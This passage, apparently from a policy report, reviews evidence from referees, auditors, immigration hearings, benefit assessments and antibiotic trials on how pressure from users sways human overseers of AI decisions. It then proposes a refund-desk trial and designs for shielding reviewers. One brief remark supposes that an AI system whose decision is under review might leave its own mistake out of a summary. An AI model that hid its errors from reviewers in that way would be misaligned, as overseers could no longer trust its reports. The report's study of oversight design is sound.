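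A crowd can affect the number of cards by changing how referees judge tackles or how players make them. An empty stadium removes both effects, so researchers have to look for results that only one of them would produce. Bryson and colleagues argue that if the players had changed, the scores should have changed too, and they found no significant change in goals or home wins. This suggests, but does not prove, that the crowd influenced the referees rather than the players. When they added matches from earlier seasons, home wins fell by 7 to 9 percentage points without a crowd, although they warn that rules and teams change between seasons.

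Research on German matches, which Bryson and colleagues discuss, gives another reason to think the referees changed their behavior. Without a crowd, referees called about one more foul per match against the home team relative to the away team. An extra foul usually leads to about 0.1 yellow cards, but the gap in yellow cards between the teams shifted by almost half a card. More fouls by players could therefore explain only a small part of the shift, unless the fouls also became worse.

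Stoppage time is a cleaner measure of referee bias because the referee alone decides it. Békés, Borza and Fleck (2024), in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, studied 6,667 matches in Europe's five leading leagues in which one team led by a single goal after 90 minutes. They used a record of every pass, foul and substitution to adjust for the time players had wasted. Referees added 13 more seconds when the home team was losing than when it was winning, about 5% of the average stoppage time. The bias was only one second smaller in empty stadiums.

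The evidence from Békés and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that crowds don't cause the bias. The margin of error on the one-second change is about ten seconds either way, so the crowd could account for as much as 11 of the roughly 14 seconds they estimate for full stadiums. Their finding about powerful clubs is firmer. Home teams that finished in the top six of their league gained 23 seconds, compared with 11 for the rest. The researchers found no sign that biased referees got more work in the prestigious European competitions. They suggest that referees respond to star players, to the host club's hospitality and perhaps to the heavy media criticism that follows a mistake against a famous team.

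All of those influences remained when the fans stayed at home. The emissions testers also faced a pressure that hiding them from car owners would not have removed. Shielding decision makers can work as designed and still change little if most of the pressure comes from elsewhere.

A smaller gap in yellow cards also doesn't show that referees made fewer mistakes. Basketball offers more direct evidence, because the NBA publishes its own reviews of calls in the last two minutes of close games. *Implicit Biases in Refereeing* (2022) used these reviews and found that refereeing had favoured the home team in about 146 more situations than expected. The bias seemed to disappear in the seasons affected by empty arenas, but it had already been shrinking. Another study of the last two minutes, cited by Békés and colleagues, found no home bias even before the arenas emptied.

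It is also unclear how crowds influence referees. *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) lists noise, duress and a more implicit social pressure among the explanations that researchers have proposed. In the model of approval thresholds, a roar changes p if the referee takes it as evidence that the tackle was bad, and raises s if the referee fears it. Empty stadiums removed both the noise and the threat, so they don't separate the two effects.

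### The Gujarat auditors

The strongest evidence that an organisation can improve decisions by making decision makers more independent comes from a trial of factory auditors by Duflo and colleagues. The trial cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up.

Under the old system, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each audit team had to renew its certificate every two years, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. The three-year limit, which resembles limits in American accounting law, did not prevent widespread false reporting while the factories still chose and paid their auditors.

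But independence was only part of the reform, which also changed the audit fee and added the repeat checks and accuracy pay. Under the old system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one would have cost at most of them. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements. The new fee covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit, so auditors could afford to do honest work, which the reform also made safer for them.

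If the regulator had assigned the auditors at random but changed nothing else, the auditors would have had less reason to flatter the factories. But they would still have been paid too little to measure everything, and nobody would have checked their work, so they might still have invented numbers, though less flattering ones. Similarly, a refund employee who is protected from angry customers could still decide badly if they have only two minutes to read each file.

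The auditors in the trial kept visiting the factories. The trial therefore supports taking away users' power to hire, fire and pay the people who judge them, but it provides no evidence that those people should refuse to meet users.

### What distance costs

Immigration courts provide some of the most worrying evidence about distance. In a 2015 study of detained immigrants in the United States, the law professor Ingrid Eagly found that those who had all their hearings by video were more likely to be deported than those who appeared in person. She wrote on Oxford Law Blogs (2015) that nearly a third of detainees attended their hearings by video, and that judges held more than 134,000 such hearings in 2012.

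According to The World's *Advocates worry about 'assembly-line justice' as video replaces some court hearings* (2018), Eagly doubted that video increases deportations by making it easier for judges to deport people, because immigrants who applied for asylum were just as likely to get it by video as in person. Suppose that 50 of every 100 detainees who appear in person apply for permission to stay, but only 40 of every 100 who appear by video do, and that half of the applicants in each group succeed. Video then leads to five more deportations per 100 people, even though the judges treat every application alike.

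Prison Legal News gives reasons why video might discourage applications. Detainees had to post their forms in advance instead of handing them to the judge, and they struggled to talk to their lawyers or follow the hearing. If these obstacles mostly put off people with weak cases, the remaining applicants should have won more often than those who appeared in person. Judges could then have been somewhat harsher over video even though success rates were equal. Recent court data won't easily settle this, because judges can choose whether to hold a hearing remotely, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes in *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Use of Remote Hearings* (2026).

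Distance can also make the facts harder to establish. Pacific Standard's *Video Hearings in Immigration Court Are Harming Immigrants’ Cases* quotes an example from an earlier GAO report, in which poor sound made it difficult to interpret what an asylum seeker was saying. The judge held another hearing in person, clarified the facts and granted asylum. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that poor sound, rather than a lack of sympathy, can cause a wrongful refusal.

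In a more rigorous test of distance, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions automatically allocated people claiming disability and sickness benefits to an assessment in person, by telephone or by video between May 2022 and March 2023. The trial included only claimants who could have used any of the three. In a written answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2025), the minister Stephen Timms said that the share of claimants who got this disability benefit "did not differ considerably" between those allocated in-person and remote assessments. He said the same of assessments of people's capability for work.

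In the ordinary statistics, by contrast, 44% of people assessed face to face for the disability benefit in 2024 got an award, compared with 57% of those assessed by telephone or video, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP face-to-face assessments seriously reduce success rates*. The gap was already 11 or 12 points in the years of the trial. The trial suggests that most of that gap reflects differences between the people assessed in each way, not the effect of meeting a claimant on the assessor. It also casts doubt on any simple rule that distance makes decision makers harsher, at least when they can still talk with the claimant.

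Equal award rates don't prove equal accuracy. If telephone assessors wrongly refused five more people in every hundred and wrongly accepted five more, the award rate would stay the same. DWP's *Health Assessment Channels Research* (2024) surveyed 7,262 claimants and found that 61% agreed the assessor had understood how their condition affected them, with no clear pattern between the three types of assessment. The quality of telephone assessments is still in dispute. Disability News Service's *Information Commission orders DWP to release secret report* (2026) says that in October 2026 the Information Commission ordered the department to release a report that had examined it.

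The British assessors also only recommended an outcome, and a case manager made the final decision. The trial therefore varied how claimants met the person who gathered the facts, not the person who made the decision. It provides little evidence about decisions made from a file alone, where nobody can ask a follow-up question.

Overseers shielded from users might become careless as well as uninformed, since people often take more care when somebody is watching. In *Legal Representation in Immigration Courts*, Benson, Coviello and colleagues (2025) sent volunteers, mostly students, to sit silently in randomly chosen hearings in New York. Judges became more likely to postpone a first hearing so that the immigrant could look for a lawyer. Immigrants whose hearings had been assigned an observer were 13.7% more likely to have a lawyer within a year.

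The effect was statistically significant only when the observers mentioned that the court's administrators knew about the visit. Most of it came from judges already inclined to grant such postponements, so observation changed the strictest judges less. Because the observers had no case before the judge and asked for nothing, this evidence supports letting somebody watch decision makers, but not letting the people they judge punish them.

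### A referee owes the crowd nothing

Football fans see roughly what the referee sees and have no right to a say in the decision. The referee therefore loses almost no useful information when they are absent, and any reduction in bias is a gain. An overseer of an AI system, however, works partly for the user, and the user may know the fact that decides the case. The football studies can at most estimate the benefit of shielding an overseer from users, and they don't measure the main drawback, which is the loss of information users could provide.

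The crowd is also a poor proxy for the user. A referee judges the players, who stayed on the pitch when the stadiums were empty and could still argue with every decision. Removing the crowd is more like hiding ten thousand angry reports from a moderator who still hears from the post's author and the first person to complain. The football evidence therefore applies better to organised campaigns than to a patient or a customer with a single request.

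The Gujarat auditors did judge the party that pressed them, but they could measure a chimney's emissions without relying on what the factory told them. Most overseers are more like asylum judges and benefit assessors, who depend on what the person they are judging tells them. Distance has had some drawbacks in asylum and benefit decisions, though the British trial suggests that a telephone call can avoid many of them.

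An overseer who hears less from the user may rely more for facts on the AI system whose mistakes the overseer is supposed to catch. If so, shielding would have a greater drawback in AI oversight than in a courtroom. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### A trial that could settle the matter

A large company whose AI system handles refunds could run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign the employees who take escalations to one of four arrangements for six months:

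- Usual contact. The customer chats with the employee, sees the employee's name and leaves a rating that counts in performance reviews.
- Contact without punishment. The chat is the same, but the customer doesn't learn the employee's name, and ratings and complaints have no effect on the employee. This resembles the protection that Glikson's participants read about.
- A go-between. A colleague talks to the customer, passes on the facts and documents, and puts the employee's questions to the customer.
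- File only. The employee sees what the AI system saw, together with its recommendation, and hears nothing more.

Comparing usual contact with contact in which the customer can't punish the decision maker would show the effect of the power to punish. Replacing the chat with a go-between would then show the effect of direct contact, and removing the go-between would show what is lost when the customer can't add anything.

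The company should assign each employee to a single condition rather than assign conditions case by case. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that keep each participant in one condition from trials that vary the condition from task to task. Varying it usually takes fewer participants, but an employee who fears bad ratings in half of the cases may stay nervous in the other half.

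To know which decisions were right, the researchers would add staged cases to the ordinary ones, much as Kravitz and colleagues sent actors to doctors. Each employee would get 40 staged cases, half sound and half unsound. In half of each group, the customer would press the employee, using the same script in every arrangement that allows a chat. The AI system would also recommend the wrong answer in half of each group. Employees would agree beforehand to receive test cases but wouldn't know which ones they were. The test cases should be hard to spot because each employee would get fewer than two a week.

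The main outcomes would be the number of wrongful approvals and the number of wrongful refusals. Before each decision, the employee would estimate the probability that the request was sound. These estimates would show whether pressure had changed the employee's beliefs or only how sure the employee had to be before approving a request. The researchers would also record the time spent checking, how often the employee corrected the AI system's mistakes, and whether customers thought they had had a fair hearing.

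Suppose employees with usual contact approve 30% of unsound requests from customers who push, and a shield cuts this to 20%. If employees differ modestly in how lenient they are (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the trial would need roughly 45 employees in each of the four arrangements, or about 180 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A big call centre could manage a trial of that size.

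Staged cases have a serious weakness because the researchers decide how many of them depend on a fact that only the customer knows, and that choice could make file-only review look harmless or disastrous. Independent reviewers should also reinvestigate a random sample of real cases from each arrangement, with all the facts and without knowing which arrangement produced the decision. Every real customer refused on the file alone should get a second review that includes a conversation, which would protect the customers and show what information the files lacked.

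The invented results below, per 1,000 real cases, show why the trial must count both kinds of error. The last two columns give the total loss when each wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 1.

| | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Loss if a wrongful approval costs 9 | Loss if a wrongful approval costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contact | 60 | 80 | 620 | 140 |
| Contact without punishment | 40 | 90 | 450 | 130 |
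| Go-between | 35 | 110 | 425 | 145 |
| File only | 30 | 180 | 450 | 210 |

With these numbers, the go-between would be best where wrongful approvals are very harmful, and contact without punishment would be best where the two errors are equally bad. File-only review would produce the fewest wrongful approvals but would never be the best option.

A result from a refund desk wouldn't settle what a hospital should do. A doctor often needs to examine the patient, and deciding real treatment from the file alone could do serious harm, so a clinical study would have to test file-only decisions on imaginary patients. It could still randomly vary whether patients' ratings and complaints affect the doctor, and whether a colleague hears the patient's request before the doctor decides.

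## Ways to protect overseers while still hearing users

A protective measure has to sort what users say. "The lining was torn when I opened the box" should reach the person who decides about the refund, while "I know your manager" shouldn't. Many messages are harder to sort, but one rule covers most of them: overseers need to know how a refusal would hurt the user, because that harm belongs in the decision, but are usually better off not knowing how it would hurt the overseers themselves. In the model, harm to the user is part of G, the loss from refusing a sound request, and harm to the overseer is s.

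Different measures limit users' access to overseers, knowledge of who they are, power to reward or punish them, and control over timing. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on overseers of AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from people who made decisions without AI.

### Letting one person listen and another decide

An organisation can limit a user's access to the person who decides their case by having another employee hear them. The user can still shout at this listener, who can't grant anything. The listener takes down the user's account, collects documents and reads a summary back so that the user can correct it. The decider works from this file and can send questions back.

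Britain's disability benefits system already divides the work roughly like this, so the arrangement is practical on a large scale, but the trial of remote assessments didn't test whether dividing the work improves decisions.

The listener's summary may leave out a detail that the decider would have asked about. Users may also press the listener to slant the summary in their favor, and the listener may write "badly torn" instead of "torn" to end an argument. Attaching the original photographs and documents reduces both risks. The AI system whose decision is under review should not write the summary, because it might omit the fact it got wrong.

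Written review replaces the conversation with a form, so the overseer no longer hears the user's voice or has someone waiting on the line. But threats also work in writing. Participants in Glikson's study only read messages, and the customer's anger still changed how much they paid. A form with separate boxes for what happened, what evidence supports it and what harm a refusal would do leaves less room for threats than a blank page.

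Written review prevents the overseer from asking a quick follow-up question, and it is a greater disadvantage for people who write badly. In experiments by Shin and colleagues, clearer writing led to more relief even when the facts were the same. An organisation that moves to written review should therefore let people give their account by phone and have an employee write it down.

### Hiding or rotating the decider

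If a shop signs a decision "the refunds team" and adds a case number, the customer can't complain about a particular employee or look that person up, but the shop still knows who decided and can check the work. The best argument for this anonymity is safety, given the stalking and threats that Reddit's moderators describe. There seems to be no good evidence that anonymity makes decisions more accurate, and judges stay independent under their own names because they have other protections.

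Keeping reviewers anonymous makes it harder for users to notice a conflict of interest. When Meta reviewed the appeal about the Somaliland news page's posts, one of the reviewers had also made the original decisions. A platform could label the people in each case "Reviewer A" and "Reviewer B", with new labels for every case. Users could then see whether a different person had heard the appeal, without learning who the reviewers were.

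Rotation gives a user a different employee each time, which stops the user from wearing one person down or returning to a lenient one. The evidence is discouraging, since false reporting remained widespread under Gujarat's old three-year limit for auditors.

Rotating overseers can even help persistent users get unsound requests approved. Suppose one shop employee in five would grant such a request. A customer who asks once has a 20% chance of success, but a customer who can start afresh with two more employees has a 49% chance. The shop should add new messages to the existing file and reopen a decision only if they contain new facts. Rotation also loses what an overseer has learned about the user, which matters far more for a patient with a long illness than for a shop customer.

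### Taking away rewards and punishments

If individual ratings don't affect pay, users can still speak freely and overseers have less to fear from them. The telemedicine studies show why this might help, but none tested it. The employer also loses a warning about overseers who are rude or lazy. It could recover some of this by asking users about courtesy separately and by comparing overseers only on ratings from users they refused, since the strictest overseers will otherwise tend to look the rudest.

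An overseer who wants to make an exception, or to reverse a refusal after hearing from the user again, can send the case to a second reviewer, who sees the facts but not any threats. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly grant 20% of unsound requests and wrongly refuse 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree to grant a request, wrongful grants fall from 20% to 4%, but wrongful refusals rise from 10% to 19%. The organisation can catch some wrongful refusals by having the second reviewer read a random sample of all refusals.

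Overseers might welcome a second opinion from a colleague. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which 12 people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants wanted to exchange views with other overseers. But they were not under social pressure, and the workshops did not test whether a second opinion improved their decisions.

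The second reviewer shouldn't be a manager who mainly wants the argument to stop. Disfani, Bagherzadeh and colleagues interviewed frontline employees about rude customers. One said a supervisor had supplied gift cards to calm such customers down, and another had permission to bend the rules to end the encounter.

Staff also need to be able to end abusive contact. The University of Maryland article on hostile customers recommends letting employees end such calls and argues that this would raise morale, but the experiments it describes did not test the idea. An employee may mistake distress for abuse, and a user who is cut off may not get to mention a decisive fact. After a conversation ends, the user should therefore still be able to send facts in writing and get an answer from whoever is deciding the case.

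### Making clinicians write down their reasons

An overseer who has to give a reason for a concession may think twice about making it. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested this on antibiotics in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, all of whom received education about prescribing guidelines. The researchers randomly gave each practice none, one, two or all three of the following for 18 months:

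- Written justification. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, the software asked for a reason, which would appear in the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would show "no justification given". Cancelling the order made the reason unnecessary.
- Peer comparison. Clinicians received monthly emails telling them whether they were among the "top performers", those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.
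- Suggested alternatives. The software listed other treatments when a clinician ordered an antibiotic.

The main outcome was how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, for which the guidelines don't recommend them.

| | Prescribing rate at the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
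| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |

The rate also fell by 11 points in the control group, perhaps because of the education or because clinicians knew researchers were counting. The prompt therefore accounts for about 7 of the 18 points in its row. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points for that effect.

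Using the prompt and peer comparison together may have had a downside. In practices that had both, about 1.4% of patients who did not get antibiotics came back with a possible bacterial infection, compared with 0.4% in the control group. The other combinations showed no significant increase.

An earlier pilot by the same research group, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect of the prompt on inappropriate prescribing. It covered only about 3,100 visits in its intervention year, and prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all the clinicians, which left little room for the prompt to reduce it further. The pilot's estimate is too imprecise to contradict the larger trial.

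The effect of prompting clinicians to justify antibiotic prescriptions faded after the prompts stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that, a year after the trial ended, inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% in this group and fallen from 14% to 12% in the control group. The gap had shrunk from about 8 points to about 2. The effect of peer comparison lasted better, with inappropriate prescribing rising from 4.8% to 6.3%. The researchers suggest that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. But its effect can also fade after the feedback stops. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a different programme of education and peer comparison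 cut prescribing from 35.2% to 23.0%, and about half of that reduction had disappeared 14 months later.

Meeker's team did not record what patients asked for, and no AI system was involved. The trial therefore shows that having to write a reason can prevent bad approvals, but not that it helps clinicians resist patients. The prompt also contained guidelines, so some clinicians may have responded to those rather than to having to write a reason.

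An organisation that copies the prompt should make good reasons quick to write. In the earlier example, pressure of 2 lowered the approval threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. If writing a reason adds a penalty of 2 to every approval, the threshold returns to 0.9 for users who push but rises to 1.1 for users who don't, so the overseer would refuse those users even when certain that their requests were sound. The penalty has to be small when the evidence is strong and large when the honest reason for approving would be that the customer was shouting.

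Overseers should also have to give a reason whenever their final decision differs from their first judgment of the file. Requiring a reason only when they override the AI system would be a mistake, because it would make agreeing with the system the easier choice.

### Taking control of the clock

If an employer publishes a deadline for decisions, users know when they will get an answer and staff know that nobody expects one sooner. When a customer writes five times to ask for a faster decision, an automatic reply can repeat the date, so the person deciding never has to see the messages. This works only if the employer hires enough people to meet the deadline, and a deadline that is too short will rush overseers more consistently than customers would. No trial seems to have tested whether published deadlines make decisions more accurate.

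Deadlines hurt users who can't wait, so those users need a separate route for urgent cases. Someone other than the person deciding the case checks whether waiting would do serious harm. If it would, the user gets an earlier answer but is no more likely to get a favourable one.

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days to decide an ordinary request for prior authorisation, but they have only 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's health. If a doctor says the case is urgent, the insurer must use the shorter deadline. The rule shows how an organisation can define urgency by the harm a delay could cause instead of by how hard someone insists, but it isn't evidence that doing so leads to better decisions.

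Users will learn to call everything urgent. If staff can rush 15 cases a day and 50 users claim urgency, the 10 who need a fast answer may wait behind the others. Checkable facts, such as how many tablets a user has left, are a better basis for priority than the word "urgent". Where accepting a false claim would waste an hour but rejecting a true one could kill someone, the organisation should tolerate false claims.

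### What the law protects

Since 1 October 2026 every employer in Japan has had to take measures against harassment by customers. Semans (2026) explains in *Every Employer in Japan Must Now Protect Its Workers From Customer Harassment* that the law covers conduct by customers or others that goes beyond what is socially acceptable and harms the employee's working environment. It applies to hospital and school users as well as shoppers, and to harassment by phone or on social media. The labour ministry's examples include threatening to post negative reviews and keeping employees on the phone for hours, so the refund customer's threat might count.

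Employers must take ten measures, including providing a place where staff can seek help, investigating incidents promptly and planning responses to the worst cases, such as banning a customer from the premises. Where possible, they should avoid leaving a worker to deal with a customer alone.

Enforcement is weak. The government can publicly name an employer that ignores a formal recommendation, but there is no direct fine for failing to take the measures. Customers only have to make an effort to behave, and the law sets no penalty if they don't.

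Under Japan's customer harassment law, a complaint within socially acceptable limits is not harassment, and a disabled person's request for accommodation is not harassment in itself (Yokota, 2026, *Japan's Customer Harassment and Job-Seeker Sexual Harassment*). But the law does not cover much of the pressure users exert, such as a regular customer swaying an employee with thanks and small gifts.

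It is too early to know what the law will achieve, because it began only in October. Nippon.com's *Survey Finds 15% of Japanese Companies Experience Customer Harassment* (2026), published in November, found that about 15% of companies had experienced customer harassment in the past year, but most of that year came before the law. *Japan erlaubt Taxifahrern übergriffige Fahrgäste die Fahrt zu verweigern* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that, from 1 December, Japanese taxi drivers also have a more specific power to tell passengers who keep harassing or threatening them to get out.

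South Korea's Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect staff from health damage caused by customers' abuse (Article 41, in an English text published by the US Trade Representative's office). If an employee suffers such damage or probably will, the employer must act, for example by suspending or changing the employee's duties. Employees can ask for this, and the employer must not dismiss or mistreat them for asking.

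The duty to act on such abuse originally covered customer service workers. South Korea extended it to all workers in 2021, with fines of up to 10 million won for violations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Relatives of CEOs Also Face a 10 Million KRW Fine*. A labour ministry guide quoted by Bizhankook, a Korean news site, lets workers stop work and leave when a customer abuses them.

A legal right may change little if a call centre worker's employer ignores it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Call centre worker's depression recognised as workplace injury after suffering verbal abuse* (2024) describes a woman who answered calls for Hyundai Motor. The authorities accepted that abuse from customers had contributed to her depression, but the outsourcing company that employed her took no protective measures.

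The Japanese and Korean laws are meant to protect workers from users' behaviour, and neither country seems to have tested whether its law changes decisions about users. Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) instead concerns the merit of users' complaints. It requires online platforms to suspend processing of reports and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must warn the person first, limit the suspension to a reasonable period and judge each case individually.

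"Manifestly" sets a high bar, because a layperson must be able to see without real analysis that the complaint is baseless. Platforms must also consider the number of baseless complaints and their share of the total, so somebody who sends 10 baseless reports out of 12 is a better candidate for suspension than somebody who sends 10 out of 400. Rudeness alone is not a ground for suspension under Article 23, so an insulting user with good complaints keeps the right to send them.

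The article protects moderators' time but does little about mass reporting. A suspended user may also have a good complaint the following week. The limit on suspension length reduces the harm to that user but doesn't remove it.

### Training people to refuse

Ditz and colleagues recommend preparing overseers for threats through role-play and clear steps for passing coercion attempts to someone more senior. They did not test this training, and they call for research on how well such defences work. The University of Maryland article suggests that employees practise listening to an angry customer while doing a complicated task on a computer. That fits the finding that hostility impairs memory, but this training was not tested either. South Korea requires safety courses to cover customers' verbal abuse, according to Asia Business Daily's *The 'Law' Has Completely Changed*, though the courses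 may not be effective.

Kamran Disfani and colleagues propose a more specific skill they call constructive resistance. The employee politely tells the customer that their behaviour is unacceptable, asks what caused it, and offers solutions that don't break the rules. People who watched such an exchange thought it was fair and were more willing to use the company again. The researchers measured bystanders' opinions, so the results don't show whether employees who learn this skill make better decisions.

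The telemedicine clinicians who learned to explain refusals are an encouraging example, but Kambam's study had no untrained comparison group, and probably few of their patients were coercing anyone. Training could also backfire by making overseers suspect manipulation too readily, much as some doctors suspected drug-seeking when a patient asked for oxycodone.

### Three designs

Each of the following designs gives the person making the decision as many of the user's facts as possible while removing as much social pressure as it can. None has been tested as a whole.

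| | Facts that reach the decider | Pressures that don't | Pressures that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Photographs, dates, why the return was late, hardship a refusal would cause | Threatened reviews, demands for a manager, calls for speed | A summary that the listener has shaded |
| Account ban | The posts, their context, translations, signs of hacking | Follower count, number of protest messages, business ties | Knowing from the news that the case is controversial |
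| Repeat prescription | Symptoms, other medicines, past reactions, tablets left | Ratings, repeated calls to reception | Tears, anger, the prospect of the next appointment |

**A refund refused by an AI agent.** The case of the torn coat would go through these steps:

1. The AI agent tells the customer why it refused and offers a person.
2. An employee who can't authorise refunds takes the customer's account, asks for clearer photographs and reads the summary back.
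3. The shop assigns the file to a decider at random. The decider notes a first view before reading the AI agent's reasons, since people may defer more to advice they see early.
4. The decider sends any questions back through the first employee, for instance whether the customer reported the tear before the return deadline.
5. If the final answer differs from the first view, the decider records which fact changed it. A colleague checks large exceptions, along with a random sample of other payments and refusals.
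6. The refunds team replies by the published date, gives its reasons and explains how to appeal.

If a customer writes "Pay me today or I'll post these photos", the person who receives the complaint passes the photos to the person deciding the case but leaves out the threat. The person who received the complaint can report the threat to a manager who isn't involved in the case.

The design is too expensive for small sums. If the extra employee costs $30 an hour and spends 20 minutes on the case, that adds $10, which is hard to justify for a $15 refund. In such cases, the shop should let one employee both chat with the customer and decide, and should not let the customer's rating affect that employee's pay.

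When a user appeals an automated account ban, the platform first tells them which posts led to the ban and which rule the posts broke. The user then explains on a form what the system misunderstood, such as that a post quoted a slur to condemn it or that someone had broken into the account. If supporters send 5,000 messages, software groups the identical ones and passes on a single copy of any new information, such as a link to the original video.

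A reviewer who had no part in the ban reads the posts, the surrounding conversation and the user's explanation, then writes a decision with reasons. For a permanent ban, a second reviewer reads the same file independently, whatever the first decided, and a third settles any disagreement. The platform answers by a published deadline. It hears cases early if delay would do serious harm, for example when a hacked account is asking the owner's friends for money.

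A drawback of hiding the follower count is that reviewers can't see how many people a mistake could harm. Wrongly banning a news page with 90,000 followers harms more people than wrongly banning a private account, and wrongly restoring a page that spreads threats does more harm when the page has a large audience. The platform can therefore use audience size to decide how many reviewers a case needs, without showing them the number. It should not use the user's value as an advertiser at all.

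Suppose a patient asks to renew a prescription for naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the clinic's software blocks the order because the record also lists a blood thinner. Taking the two together increases the risk of serious bleeding. A nurse or pharmacist asks the patient about symptoms, other medicines and how many tablets remain. The patient may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the hospital stopped the blood thinner last month.

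The clinician reads these answers and the alert, and records a provisional decision before speaking to the patient. If the hospital confirms that it stopped the blood thinner, the clinician can update the record and prescribe. If the patient is still taking it, the clinician explains the danger and discusses other ways to treat the pain. If the clinician first meant to refuse but then prescribes, they write down the new fact that justified the change. "Patient very upset" would be a weak reason. A pharmacist who hasn't spoken to the patient checks the reason before the clinic releases the drug. If a gap in treatment would itself be dangerous, as with some epilepsy drugs, the case goes to a clinician immediately.

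The clinic should also make sure it doesn't just move the pressure to the pharmacy counter. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Apotheken werden immer häufiger das Ziel von übergriffigen Patienten*, reports that abusive patients are a growing problem for Japanese pharmacies and that the pharmacists' association has made posters to prevent conflicts.

### Why the clinic allows the least separation

The platform already holds most of the evidence about a banned account, and the shop can collect photographs and dates before anyone decides. But a clinician often doesn't know what evidence is needed until the patient starts talking. For example, a patient mentions tiredness, the clinician asks about black stools, and the answer suggests internal bleeding. A listener who didn't know what the tiredness might mean wouldn't have asked that question.

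The clinician may also have to examine the patient, and some of what they learn is both information and pressure. Tears can be a sign of severe pain, but they also make it harder to say no, and nobody can remove that effect without losing the information. The clinician also has to explain the risks and learn what the patient is willing to accept, which is difficult to do through a go-between.

Patients may tell a doctor they know things they would leave off a form, such as drinking, missed doses or suicidal thoughts. Rotating doctors to prevent pressure from patients would lose some of that trust. Expecting to see a patient again makes it awkward for a doctor to refuse a request, but the next appointment is also when the doctor finds out whether the decision was right.
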